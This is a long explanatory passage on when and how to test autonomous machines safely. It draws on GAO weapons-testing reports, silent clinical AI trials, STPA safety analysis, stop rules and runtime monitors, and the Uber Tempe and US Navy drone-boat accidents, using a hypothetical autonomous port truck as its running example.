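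DarkStar, by contrast, first flew less than two years after the programme began, so the flight test was hardly late, but the team had skipped the steps before it. It had not properly tested the fuel system on the ground, it used commercial parts without checking that they suited a military aircraft, and it saved money by not building the usual ground replica of the hydraulic and mechanical systems. GAO lists the poor simulation among the causes of the crash. After the first flight, testers raised concerns about the drone's stability, but managers overruled them to keep to the schedule.

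THAAD's managers also cut ground tests and expected to make up for them with flight tests. Reviewers later concluded that fairly standard checks before launch could have revealed the software fault that made the fourth flight fail. Testing the seeker, the part that finds the target, should have revealed the contamination that spoiled the sixth flight. The team also learned less than it could have from each failure because it had left measuring instruments off the missile, partly to save weight. Nearly every flight also carried a different version of the seeker, which made the failures harder to learn from.

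A simple fault can also hide a more serious one. If a missile fails to separate from its booster, testers learn little from the flight about whether the seeker can follow a target. If the port's prototype stops every ten minutes because its radio drops out, it may never spend long enough near the workers for testers to see how it responds to someone crouching.

GAO found that the companies worked towards three levels of maturity. Each part works by itself at the first level, the parts work together in a controlled setting at the second, and they work together in a realistic setting at the third. The companies tried to reach the first two levels early to leave fewer surprises for the third. AT&T, another of the five, held its hardest tests early, an approach it called "break it big early", to expose weak points in the design.

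Boeing assigned 300 engineers to fix problems with its 747-400 airliner that testing had not revealed earlier. For its next design, the 777-200, it linked more than 60 laboratories into one that ran real aircraft systems in simulated flight. This added about 2,000 hours of testing. Flight tests still revealed new problems, but too few to cause a rush to fix them. Intel changed its methods after a flaw in the first Pentium processor cost it about $500 million in replacements. It then estimated that it was finding 95% of its design errors before making a physical chip.

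So GAO's cases support early testing of parts, and of the parts together on the ground, more clearly than they support sending an immature machine into the real world. In the port example, they support the simulation in plan A, but support plan C only if the prototype has already passed its tests on a closed site.

The comparison has weaknesses. GAO chose the companies because they had good records, and much of its information about them came from their own staff. It didn't look for companies that had tested early and failed anyway. In one chapter it credits better testing for Boeing's reduction of more than 60% in changes, errors and rework, and in another it credits a new computer design tool for the same reduction. Both may have helped, so the figure can't show how much of the reduction came from early testing.

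SLAM-ER also shows that running many tests early isn't enough. Its team ran more than 6,200 tests during development but left out known problems with the missile SLAM-ER was based on. Some flight tests were also too easy. In one, the ground crew warmed the target area to help the missile's heat-sensing seeker.

### Why managers put off tests

A programme manager may delay a test even when the rule favours an early one. GAO found that a weapon programme has to compete for money every year and can lose the next instalment if it fails a test. Until it is tested, its supporters can still point to the performance they expect. A failed test would hurt the manager this year, while much of the saving in repairs would come later and might go to someone else.

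The companies had more reason to want bad news early, because they were spending their own money and had to sell the product. DuPont redefined a failed test as one from which the company learned nothing, so a test in which the product broke could count as a success. It often rewarded teams that showed their own project no longer deserved its resources.

Testers can also demand unnecessary tests. One weapon programme manager told GAO that testers had insisted on checking requirements the customer no longer wanted, because the regulations supported them. GAO calls this hollow testing, since it satisfies a rule but nobody learns anything from it.

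GAO first recommended that the Pentagon stop scheduling major tests in the same budget year as major funding decisions. The Pentagon objected that this would delay weapons and raise their cost, and GAO instead proposed requiring programmes to show a set level of maturity before major approvals. The port company could reduce the same pressure by promising its project manager that a bad result in the prototype test won't by itself end the project.

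### What GAO reports now

A quarter of a century later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found much the same pattern. For the two routes through which the Pentagon spends most of its weapons money, its test policies still largely followed a linear approach, in which testing begins once the requirements and design are sufficiently settled. In nearly half of the eight programmes whose documents GAO examined, officials said they had not asked testers for advice while drawing up the programme's overall plan. Involving testers late can cause delays. Air Force testers said that in some cases it took an extra year of negotiation to get data and models from a contractor.

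GAO made 13 recommendations, including earlier involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and the use of digital twins, computer models that engineers keep matched to a particular real system. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Pentagon and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to and revised the wording. It describes testing as "the canary in the coal mine" because a test often reveals trouble that began with unrealistic plans.

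If a programme is late because its technology doesn't work yet, testing earlier will reveal the problem sooner but won't make the technology ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of 40 programmes that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. Programmes on this route are supposed to finish within five years. GAO recommended that programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

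According to the same assessment, major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly presents this total time as a delay. The article also reports that the Navy's MQ-25, a drone that will fly from aircraft carriers, is two and a half years late in reaching initial service, and that design changes based on testing could delay it further.

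The Pentagon has also cut staff at the office that oversees its most realistic tests. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff have more programmes to watch, sometimes in fields they don't know well. They told GAO that this makes weapons more likely to reach users with undocumented shortcomings. In terms of the three plans, more flaws could go undetected until operation, when they cost the most.

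### Going out early to learn the requirements

The three-plan example assumes that the flaws are already in the requirements, where someone could notice them. For a machine that works among the public, part of the difficulty is finding out what to require. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019), a report for the self-driving company Five AI, treats this as the main reason to gather data and test vehicles on the road. No existing record describes everything a vehicle might meet, so any specification written without data from the road will have gaps.

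Their list of things to discover includes unusual road markings, misleading maps, lighting that defeats several sensors at once, and the ways people break traffic rules. When a vehicle meets something new, the team adds a requirement, improves the simulator, writes a new test case, or does some combination of these. The team must understand the requirements before it can check the vehicle against them, so at least some of this work has to happen early.

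A team can learn much of this without a live test. An ordinary car with cameras and a human driver can record strange road markings. If cameras on an ordinary port tractor revealed the crouching workers during the design phase, the fix would cost 3 units instead of 21, saving $360,000. Filming would add almost no danger to the yard.

Other items on the list do need a vehicle that drives itself. Koopman and colleagues want to learn how the presence of an automated vehicle affects other road users' behavior, including that of people who deliberately interfere with it. Port workers might start stepping in front of the truck once they learn that it always stops. Recordings from a human-driven tractor would not show that habit, and the simulator would include it only if somebody had guessed it.

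Koopman and colleagues also warn against going onto the road too soon. California requires companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive on average between disengagements, the moments when control passes from the automated system back to a human driver. Koopman and colleagues argue that treating this figure as a measure of safety encourages companies to test prematurely and discourages drivers from intervening. They also reject proving a vehicle safe mainly by driving it, because every failure leads to a new version and the testing has to start again.

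### Changing software between flights

The X-62A team flew its software while it was still immature and kept changing it. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. AI models began flying it in December 2022 under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA says that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI model, though DARPA says they did not need to during the dogfights.

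The contrast with DarkStar helps explain why this could be a reasonable choice. DarkStar's team flew a new aircraft with poorly tested parts. The X-62A's airframe had been flying since the 1990s, so most of the uncertainty was in the software, which a pilot could override. The safety pilots lowered the chance of losing the aircraft, but they also risked their own lives, which made any accident more serious.

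The main benefit of flying early may have been a better simulator rather than the saving in repairs. Software that a team can change between flights probably has a fairly flat cost curve, so the timing rule gives little reason to fly early. But early flights can show where a simulator differs from the real aircraft, and the team can then correct the simulator before using it to develop the next version. The rule leaves out this benefit unless the team counts the extra flaws it will find with the better simulator. DARPA's figures don't show how large the benefit was, because the number of changed lines isn't a count of flaws and no second team waited to fly for comparison.

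The port company could copy the arrangement by fitting its driving computer to an ordinary tractor with proven brakes and keeping a driver at the wheel. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends such stand-in vehicles, which it calls surrogate platforms. It also warns that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the people who design, develop and test it. The tractor's driver would keep some of that responsibility during the early runs, but the test team would still have to decide whether the software was fit to operate around port workers.

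### Setting the date by what works

What a prototype can do is a better guide to whether it is ready for testing than the scheduled date. For the 777-200, Boeing listed what each part had to do and set a date by which each function had to be ready for testing. GAO gives the example of a flight control with ten functions. If a test should cover seven but the control can perform only four, the team will learn less and have to check the other three later.

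The port company could make a similar list for its prototype test. Suppose the test depends on seven functions, including detecting a standing person, stopping for one, and keeping the camera and brake logs on the same clock. If only four work on the planned day, and the expected saving falls proportionally from $560,000 to $320,000, the company would expect to lose at least $30,000 by going ahead, because the test still costs $150,000 and the added risk at least $200,000. It would do better to repair the other three functions first, or to use the day for a cheaper run on a closed site.

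## Planning a live test so that it does no harm

When the port company tests its truck in the yard, it wants to learn whether the truck will be safe in daily use, and it has to keep people safe during the test. Montes (2016), then a US Air Force flight-test engineer, treats these as separate goals in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*. He asks testers to analyse the whole "system during test", which includes the new item, the existing equipment around it, and the instruments, staff and procedures added only for the test.

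For the port truck, the framework includes the supervisor in the cab, the temporary camera bracket, the dummy and the radio link to the test office. Any of these can contribute to an accident that could not happen with the finished truck. For example, a technician might climb up to adjust the bracket just as someone in the office restarts the run.

### Dangers that come with testing

Testers usually work with immature software. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems accepts that testers may have to run a system before anyone fully understands its risks. It also warns against "fly-fix-fly", or repairing dangerous faults only after they cause a failure.

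A test may also need some safeguards switched off. In the flight tests that Montes studied, two aircraft flew in formation, both with proven software that steers away from a collision. The crews put the software in standby first, presumably so that it wouldn't interrupt the manoeuvres. The port team might similarly disable a bumper sensor that stops the truck at every puddle.

Testers also concentrate risk when they seek out hazardous conditions. Suppose the truck would normally meet a crouching worker in low sun once a month, and one such meeting in 1,000 would injure someone. If the team stages 100 of these meetings in a week with real people, the chance of an injury that week is about 10%, a risk that ordinary work would spread over more than eight years.

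The supervisor is a weak safeguard after several uneventful hours. The guidebook advises testers to measure how people and machines work together under stress, heavy workload and fatigue. It also warns that safety is harder to ensure when the supervisor is remote or sees events late.

Montes writes that testers exist to take on the added risk of unproven systems. But a lorry driver who comes to collect a container has not agreed to that risk and may not know that the truck drives itself. The company can't ask everyone who enters the yard for consent, so it should plan the test to add as little as possible to their usual risk.

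### Choosing the question and the authority

To plan a test, the team needs a more specific question than "Is the truck safe?", such as "Does the software ever command the truck to move while a worker is between its trailer and the next one?" The team can answer that from a log, without letting the software move anything.

A system's authority is how far its outputs can take effect. The team should give the system only as much authority as the test needs to answer its question.

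| Authority | What the truck's software may do | What the test cannot reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | Write commands to a log while a person drives | How people and machines would react to those commands |
| Supervised | Drive, with a person on board ready to take over | What would have happened without the takeover, or with a less alert supervisor |
| Restricted | Drive with nobody on board, but only in one lane, by day and at low speed | What happens outside those limits |
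| Full | Do all its intended work | Hazards too rare to appear during the test, and the effects of later changes |

Shadow mode works well for judging single decisions but poorly for sequences of them. If the human driver moves off at 10 km/h when the software would have waited, two seconds later the tractor is more than five metres from where the software would have left it. From then on, the cameras record the results of the driver's choice, so the log cannot show whether a worker would have stepped back, waved the tractor on or walked in front of it if it had waited.

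Supervised running shows those reactions, but a skilled supervisor can hide a hazard by stepping in early. The team can replay the moments after a takeover in a simulator, though the simulator may be inaccurate. It's harder to work out how an ordinary supervisor would have coped. Montes notes that test pilots learn to fly like less experienced pilots when they judge an aircraft's handling, but that it is hard to find many other tasks where testers can train to behave like novices.

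Restricting the system's authority protects people but also limits what the team can learn from the test. A month at walking pace provides little evidence of how well the truck can stop a loaded trailer from full speed on wet ground, and workers may take more risks around a slow truck than a fast one. Full authority removes these limits but exposes everyone in the yard to any hazards the team has missed.

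Hospitals use a similar scale. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes silent deployment, another name for shadow mode, from two arrangements in which the output affects care. In one, a staff member reviews each output before anyone uses it. In the other, the system acts first and staff check some of its actions afterwards. A silent trial compares outputs with what happened to patients, while a trial with human review also produces a record of edits and overrides. An override shows only that the reviewer disagreed with the system, and the reviewer may have been wrong.

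### A silent trial in a children's hospital

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of an AI model that predicts how long a child with a heart condition will stay in hospital. The researchers connected their best-performing model to the hospital's computers, and it made a prediction for each of the 1,052 admissions to three heart services from January to June 2024. The system stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, and the researchers later compared them with the actual stays, month by month.

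Hiding the predictions from staff protected both the patients and the measurement. If staff had seen a prediction of five days, they might have planned the discharge for the fifth day and made the prediction come true. But because the predictions were hidden, the trial can't show whether they would help anyone plan beds, or whether they would lead staff to send a child home too early.

The monthly results can reveal only large changes. With about 175 admissions a month, the margin of error on a monthly accuracy figure is up to about seven percentage points, compared with about three points for the whole six months. A gradual decline of two or three points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

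A silent trial can measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends freezing the model first, then checking for missing data, delays, differences between groups of patients, and how often the model is applied to a patient it was not designed for. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds the frequency of alerts. The port team would want to check nearly the same things, because a truck that brakes unnecessarily every two minutes is useless even if it detects every person.

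Shadow mode can also supply evidence for a safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in Britain's National Health Service that first ran with its outputs hidden from radiologists. The team later reviewed these outputs and used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case.

Even in a silent test, people may come to harm if nobody acts on what the test finds. If the AI model correctly marks a tumour that the radiologist has missed, the patient benefits only if somebody looks at the output in time. The port's log could likewise show a human driver repeatedly passing too close to workers. Before a silent test starts, the team should decide who will check for such findings, how soon, and what that person may do about them without spoiling the comparison.

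*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them in different ways and have no formal guidance to follow. A reviewer therefore learns very little from "we ran it in shadow mode" without the dates, the number of cases, the software version and the comparison used.

### Analysing the test itself

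Montes compared two safety plans for the same flight tests. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School wanted to test software that flies an aircraft as a wingman, keeping its position beside or behind a lead aircraft flown by a human. Two pilots sat in the wingman aircraft. One set up each manoeuvre and switched the software on, and the other, the safety pilot, could take control at any moment.

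The students wrote their safety plan in the usual way, by naming hazards and listing their causes. Montes wrote another using STPA, the method of examining each command in a system for ways it could be unsafe. He had read the technical plan and the students' description of the project, but he didn't look at their safety measures until he had finished his own.

| | Students' plan | Montes's plan |
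| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Causes or unsafe commands | 3 causes | 392 unsafe commands |
| Measures to prevent a hazard | 13 | 46, of which 28 were new |
| Working time | About 10 hours | About 60 hours |

The students listed only one hazard, a mid-air collision during formation manoeuvres, which is an accident rather than a hazard. They gave its causes as crew error, a software error and losing sight of the other aircraft. Montes started from four dangerous states: flying too close to another aircraft, flying too close to the ground, losing stable flight and leaving the test area.

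Two of Montes's findings involved the pilots' equipment. A pilot typed in a height difference to keep the wingman safely below the lead aircraft, but the panel required an extra digit for tenths of a foot. A pilot who forgot that digit would get a tenth of the intended gap, such as 60 feet instead of 600, so Montes had the pilot read the number aloud to the safety pilot. He also found that the lead pilot could send the wingman a request by pressing a button but got no sign that it had arrived, so Montes added a radio confirmation.

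The counts make the plans look more different than they are. Montes says he could have merged some of the 392 unsafe commands, and several of his measures only made firm requirements of passing remarks in the students' documents. He also missed one of the students' measures, a minimum height of 5,000 feet above the ground, which mattered because some routes ran near mountains. The students didn't fly under his plan, which was a trial of the method, so the comparison can't show whether it would have prevented an accident. But the missing digit is a good example of a danger that "crew error" is too vague to reveal.

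STPA took six times as long. However, Montes estimates that a team familiar with the aircraft could have done it in about 40 hours, which for the port company is one week of an engineer's time.

The Department of Defense guidebook describes a similar exercise by Bowers and Thomas in 2023, before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The project had already been through the required safety and airworthiness processes, but their team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some instructions for handing control between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might have been dangerous. The guidebook adds that the quality of an STPA varies widely with the people who do it, and that the method doesn't produce probabilities.

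### What the safety driver believes

A supervisor can take over in time only if they know whether the vehicle is driving itself. In *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, researchers at the University of Warwick applied STPA to the safety driver of a prototype road vehicle designed to drive without human help under set conditions.

In the main example, the vehicle approaches a roundabout too fast and the safety driver brakes too late. The automated system is off, but the driver may believe that it is on, that it will slow the vehicle down, and that the roundabout is still some distance away. The driver could think the system is on, for example, because they rely on a dashboard display that updates late.

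The researchers turn this chain into a test by delaying the display as the vehicle nears the roundabout. The test passes only if the driver does not form the false belief and the reason behind that belief does not apply either. The second condition matters because a driver who relies entirely on the display might still brake in time on a clear day, when the roundabout is easy to see.

This is a useful way to check the safeguard that a live test relies on, but it weakens that safeguard while the vehicle is moving. The researchers used their scenarios in simulation and in the real world. The port company should begin with a simulator or a parked truck. On a moving truck, it should add a second person who knows about the delay and has a separate stop button. The company also has to find out what the supervisor believed, probably by asking immediately afterwards. A supervisor who expects a trick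 will watch the display more carefully than usual.

### Setting the stop rules

A stop rule needs something to measure, a limit, a person or device that acts, and a consequence. "Stop if the truck behaves unsafely" gives only the consequence, so the supervisor has to decide what counts as unsafe while the truck is moving.

A live test should have limits that stop it well before it becomes dangerous. During the wingman tests, the two aircraft had to stay at least 500 feet apart while rejoining. The crew entered a height difference of 600 feet to allow for small variations in altitude. If neither crew had seen the other aircraft by the time they were two nautical miles apart, they had to abandon the manoeuvre and the safety pilot had to take control.

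The port company can calculate a similar limit from the truck's stopping distance:

$$s = v(t_r + t_b) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the supervisor's reaction time, $t_b$ the delay before the brakes take hold and $a$ the deceleration. Suppose a supervisor reacts in 1.5 seconds, the brakes take another 0.5 seconds, and a loaded truck slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. The truck needs 3.4 metres to stop from 5 km/h, 8.1 metres from 10 km/h and 21.4 metres from 20 km/h. For tests at 5 km/h, the team might double the stopping distance and tell the supervisor to brake if anyone comes within seven metres of the truck's path and the truck has not begun to slow down.

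The same arithmetic shows that a supervisor can't protect a worker who is already crouching between trailers. If the truck starts to roll towards the worker, gaining 0.5 metres per second every second, it will travel about 1.3 metres before the supervisor can stop it, and the worker may have less room than that. So the plan has to keep the truck from moving while anyone is in the gap.

Some events, such as a failure of the emergency stop, should end the test the first time they happen. For others, the team can set a limit. Suppose the team would accept one safety takeover by the supervisor in every 50 hours of running, and halts the test after two in an eight-hour shift. A truck that just meets the standard would trigger this rule in about 1% of shifts. A truck ten times worse would trigger it in 47% of shifts, and would have a 96% chance of triggering it within five. Halting after one takeover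 would catch the worse truck sooner, but it would also halt the acceptable one in about 15% of shifts, and people may stop taking a rule seriously if it often halts the test without good reason.

It should be easier to stop a test than to restart it. In the wingman aircraft, the safety pilot could take control from both the software and the other pilot by touching the flight controls, without anyone's agreement. In the port, any worker should be able to stop the truck, but restarting it should require the test director and a safety officer to agree. The Department of Defense guidebook does not cover organisational roles and responsibilities, so a team that follows it still has to decide who can stop and restart a test. The team also has to follow its written rules under pressure on the day of the test, which some teams have failed to do.

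### A separate way to stop

A live test needs a way to stop that still works when the system under test fails. Suppose the truck's software misses a person once in 100 encounters and the emergency stop fails once in 100 uses. If these failures are independent, they will happen together once in 10,000 encounters. But if the software and the emergency stop run on the same computer, and it freezes once in 1,000 encounters, disabling both, the chance of both failing rises to about 11 in 10,000.

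The guidebook recommends runtime assurance, in which a separate program with fixed rules monitors the system and can take over to bring it to a safe state. This program can work without information about how the AI model reaches its decisions. For example, it might brake whenever the truck exceeds 6 km/h or leaves its lane. According to the guidebook, defining the boundary of safe behaviour is a significant challenge, and the team has to verify the extra program too. The program also needs its own source of information, because if it gets its list of nearby people from the truck's AI model, it will miss anyone the model misses.

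For the truck, a radio stop button could release the air that holds the parking brakes off, so that springs apply them without the driving computer. The button should send a constant signal, and the truck should brake if the signal stops. For an AI agent that works only with software, the equivalent is an administrator who can cut its network connection and cancel its passwords from a machine the agent can't reach.

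Sometimes the team wants to test a safeguard itself. Montes gives the example of a pilot who deliberately makes an aircraft unstable to find out whether an emergency command will recover it. The plan then needs some other protection, since the command may not work. Similarly, a team testing whether the truck stops for people needs another way to keep them safe if it doesn't.

Stopping the truck can also cause harm, for example if it halts under a moving crane. The team should work out in advance where the truck can stop safely, and keep it away from places where it can't.

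### Getting the plan reviewed

At the Air Force test centre that Montes studied, senior engineers and operators from outside the squadron review each safety plan, and plans with a higher estimated risk need approval from a higher level of management. This arrangement is sound, but Montes found weaknesses in the material the reviewers were given, which had written worksheets and a chart of risks but no diagram of who controlled what. The result of a review depended on what the planners had thought of and on who happened to be on the panel that day.

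He also read several hundred of the centre's old worksheets and judged that only 40% of their titles described a hazard in the STPA sense. The rest named an accident or one particular cause. That is a strict standard for people who were using a different method, but the result suggests that reviewers often checked lists without a shared idea of what belonged on them.

The port company should give its reviewers the control diagram, the list of unsafe commands and the calculations behind each limit. At least one reviewer should have no stake in the schedule, and someone should represent the yard workers. The reviewers need the power to refuse the test as well as comment on it.

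### Widening the conditions

The guidebook recommends testing mostly in simulation at first and adding real people and equipment as the system matures. Its progression for flight software starts with simulated aircraft, moves to small, cheap drones and then a modified fighter, and ends with the intended aircraft. It also describes task-based certification, in which a system is approved for one task at a time, much as a trainee is.

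In the wingman project, a third aircraft could join to take photographs, but only for manoeuvres that the other two had already flown without trouble. The port team could likewise let people near the truck only during tasks it has already performed well with nobody around.

It helps to change one condition at a time. If the team doubles the speed, moves to the night shift and brings in new workers in the same week, it won't know which change caused a failure. Each step also needs its own evidence and limits. Three hundred successful couplings by day don't show that the truck's sensors work in the dark. Raising the speed from 5 to 10 km/h more than doubles the stopping distance.

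A new version of the AI model should return to shadow mode before it drives near people again, because retraining can change more than the fault it was meant to fix.

### A one-page plan for the port truck

The figures in this plan are invented, and a real team would replace them with its own measurements. The plan tests recognition and movement separately so that nobody has to crouch in front of a truck that is free to move. It uses real workers to test whether the software recognises a crouching person, and a dummy to test whether the truck stays still when it should.

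Question: does the software ever command the truck to move while someone is between its trailer and the next one?

| Stage | Authority and place | People nearby | Move on after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Shadow mode on an ordinary tractor in the working yard, by day | Port workers doing their normal jobs | 300 hand couplings with no command to move while a worker is in the gap |
| 2 | Supervised, on a closed lane, up to 5 km/h | Test crew only, with a dummy in the gap | 300 staged couplings with no movement |
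| 3 | Supervised, in one lane of the working yard, by day, up to 5 km/h | Port workers, who lock the drive with a key before entering the gap | 150 hours with no safety takeover |

In stage 3, the software keeps running while the drive is locked, and the log records any command to move. By the rule of three, stage 1 supports a claim that the software gives such a command in fewer than one coupling in 100. If workers forget the key once in 1,000 couplings, and stage 3 involves 375 couplings, the chance of the truck moving with someone in the gap is at most about 0.4%. That figure assumes the two failures are independent. A worker in a hurry might both forget the key and crouch in an unusual way, so a crew member also checks the key at every coupling.

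| What the team monitors | Limit | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from a person to the truck's path, if the truck is not braking | 7 metres | The supervisor stops the truck and records a safety takeover |
| Safety takeovers | 2 in an eight-hour shift | Testing ends until the reviewers have seen the logs |
| Person in the gap with the drive unlocked | 1 | The stage ends |
| Command to move while a person is in the locked gap | 1 | The stage ends, because only the key protected the worker |
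| Speed | 6 km/h | A separate monitor brakes the truck, and the shift's testing ends |
| Loss of the stop button's signal | 0.5 seconds | The truck brakes by itself, and the third loss ends the shift's testing |
| Emergency stop from 5 km/h, checked each morning | 2 metres | The truck does not drive that day |
| Difference between the camera and brake clocks | 0.1 seconds | Testing pauses until a technician corrects it |
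| Supervisor's time at the controls | 45 minutes | Another supervisor takes over |

Anyone in the yard may stop the truck, but only the test director and the port's safety officer together may restart it. An outside engineer, the safety officer and a workers' representative review the plan before each stage, and any of them can reject it. A first-aider is present whenever the truck drives itself, and the crew keeps a route clear for an ambulance. If anyone changes the software, the team goes back to stage 1.

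## Running the test and knowing when to stop

The port company's plan sets limits for the dangers its team has thought of, such as a worker within seven metres of the truck's path. Once the truck is running, it will probably do something no limit covers, and the people in the yard will have to decide whether to continue the test.

### Signs of trouble

Near misses are the most obvious sign that a test should stop. If one dangerous incident in 50 injures somebody and the rest are near misses, a crew that waits for an injury before stopping will let 49 near misses go by on average.

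Takeovers can rise without breaking any limit. Under the port plan, testing ends after two safety takeovers in an eight-hour shift. If the supervisor takes over once in each of five shifts, no shift reaches that limit. But a truck that just met the company's standard of one takeover in 50 hours would need five or more in a 40-hour week only about once in 700 weeks. Someone should therefore add up the takeovers for each week as well as each shift.

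A falling count may mean that the truck has improved or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention. The crew can tell which only by watching the supervisor.

Some unexpected behaviour matters even when nobody is near the truck. If the truck rolls back half a metre in an empty lane before it pulls away, the crew has misunderstood something about the brakes. People easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected such behaviour, so it helps to write down their predictions before each run.

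The last sign is an alarm that somebody has explained away. The explanation may well be right, but the crew should work out what else would be true if it were, and then check. These entries from a port test log are invented:

| Surprise | First explanation | What should follow if it is right | What the crew found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truck stops with nobody near | Sunlight reflecting off a puddle | No such stops on dry days | Three stops on a dry day, so the cause is something else |
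| The supervisor takes over twice in 20 passes of one corner | A parked crane blocks the cameras' view | Fewer takeovers once the crane has moved | None in the next 40 passes, so the explanation may be right |
| The truck rolls back before pulling away | The lane slopes | No rolling on level ground | It rolls on level ground too, so the brakes may be releasing early |

### How a surprise becomes normal

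The first time the truck stops for no visible reason, the crew will probably halt the test and read the log. By the tenth time, the supervisor may just press the restart button. The crew has got used to the stops without learning anything more about their cause. Safety specialists call this the normalisation of deviance.

It happens partly because each harmless repeat looks like good evidence that the next one will be harmless too, when it is only weak evidence. If each unexplained stop had a 2% chance of injuring someone, for example because another truck was close behind, ten stops would still have an 82% chance of causing no injuries. Ten harmless stops are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 26% per stop.

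False alarms have a similar effect. If only one alarm in 200 is real, a supervisor who ignores every alarm will be right 99.5% of the time and will feel like a good judge of alarms. Spending ten minutes on each of the 200 would take about 33 hours, which is well worth it if the real one comes before a serious accident. But the time spent visibly delays this month's work, while a prevented accident goes unnoticed.

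### A test car in Tempe

In March 2018, Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. Each car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with one human operator who had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

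According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking into the car's path.

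With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car travelled about another 60 feet during the delay, and the operator got no alert when it began. When the delay ended, the braking that the engineers allowed could no longer prevent the crash. They had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in that situation, without braking hard to soften the impact.

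The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of such tests.

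Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. There were probably more, because supervisors usually looked at the in-car video only after somebody had reported a possible violation. The company dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine. That dealt with the individuals, but the violations were also evidence that the test's main safeguard often didn't work. NTSB's investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash.

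Uber also had reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber used moving dummies to train operators for these encounters. Yet its engineers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian.

The fleet had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. Even if the software had never changed, the rule of three would support only a claim of fewer than one death per 187,000 miles. A good record can also make a test more dangerous, because research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when the failures are rare.

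Two earlier decisions had left the operator with little backup. In autumn 2017, Uber went from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars. It argued that one person could now do both jobs because a new tablet made it easier to record events. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse, though a British research centre got similar results with a dummy on a closed course.

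The operator could stop the car at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. It is less clear who would have stopped the whole programme. Uber had no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations handled those duties and was also responsible for running tests. The company halted its road tests everywhere the day after the crash. It later introduced a system that lets any employee report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

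### Drone boats off California

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy had two accidents within weeks of each other while testing small uncrewed boats off California. On 23 June, a support boat was towing one of the drones out of a harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* said the drone had received an "inadvertent command", but didn't say whether a person or a machine had sent it.

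The Navy cut the test short, held a safety stand-down and said it was adding safety procedures. In another test in July, a drone boat stalled. Reuters, which obtained videos, reported that officials were still trying to fix the software problem when a second drone boat hit the stalled boat. The Maritime Executive (2025) writes that the footage shows the second boat arriving at high speed, riding over the front of the first and appearing to continue on its course. No injuries were reported.

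The June accident was a possible warning for July, but its usefulness as a warning depends on the cause. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and the separate software that controlled them. If so, the June accident revealed a problem that could affect any of the boats anywhere, and better towing procedures would not have fixed it. But this is one anonymous account, and the Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, later paused a software contract worth close to $20 million, according to two other unnamed people.

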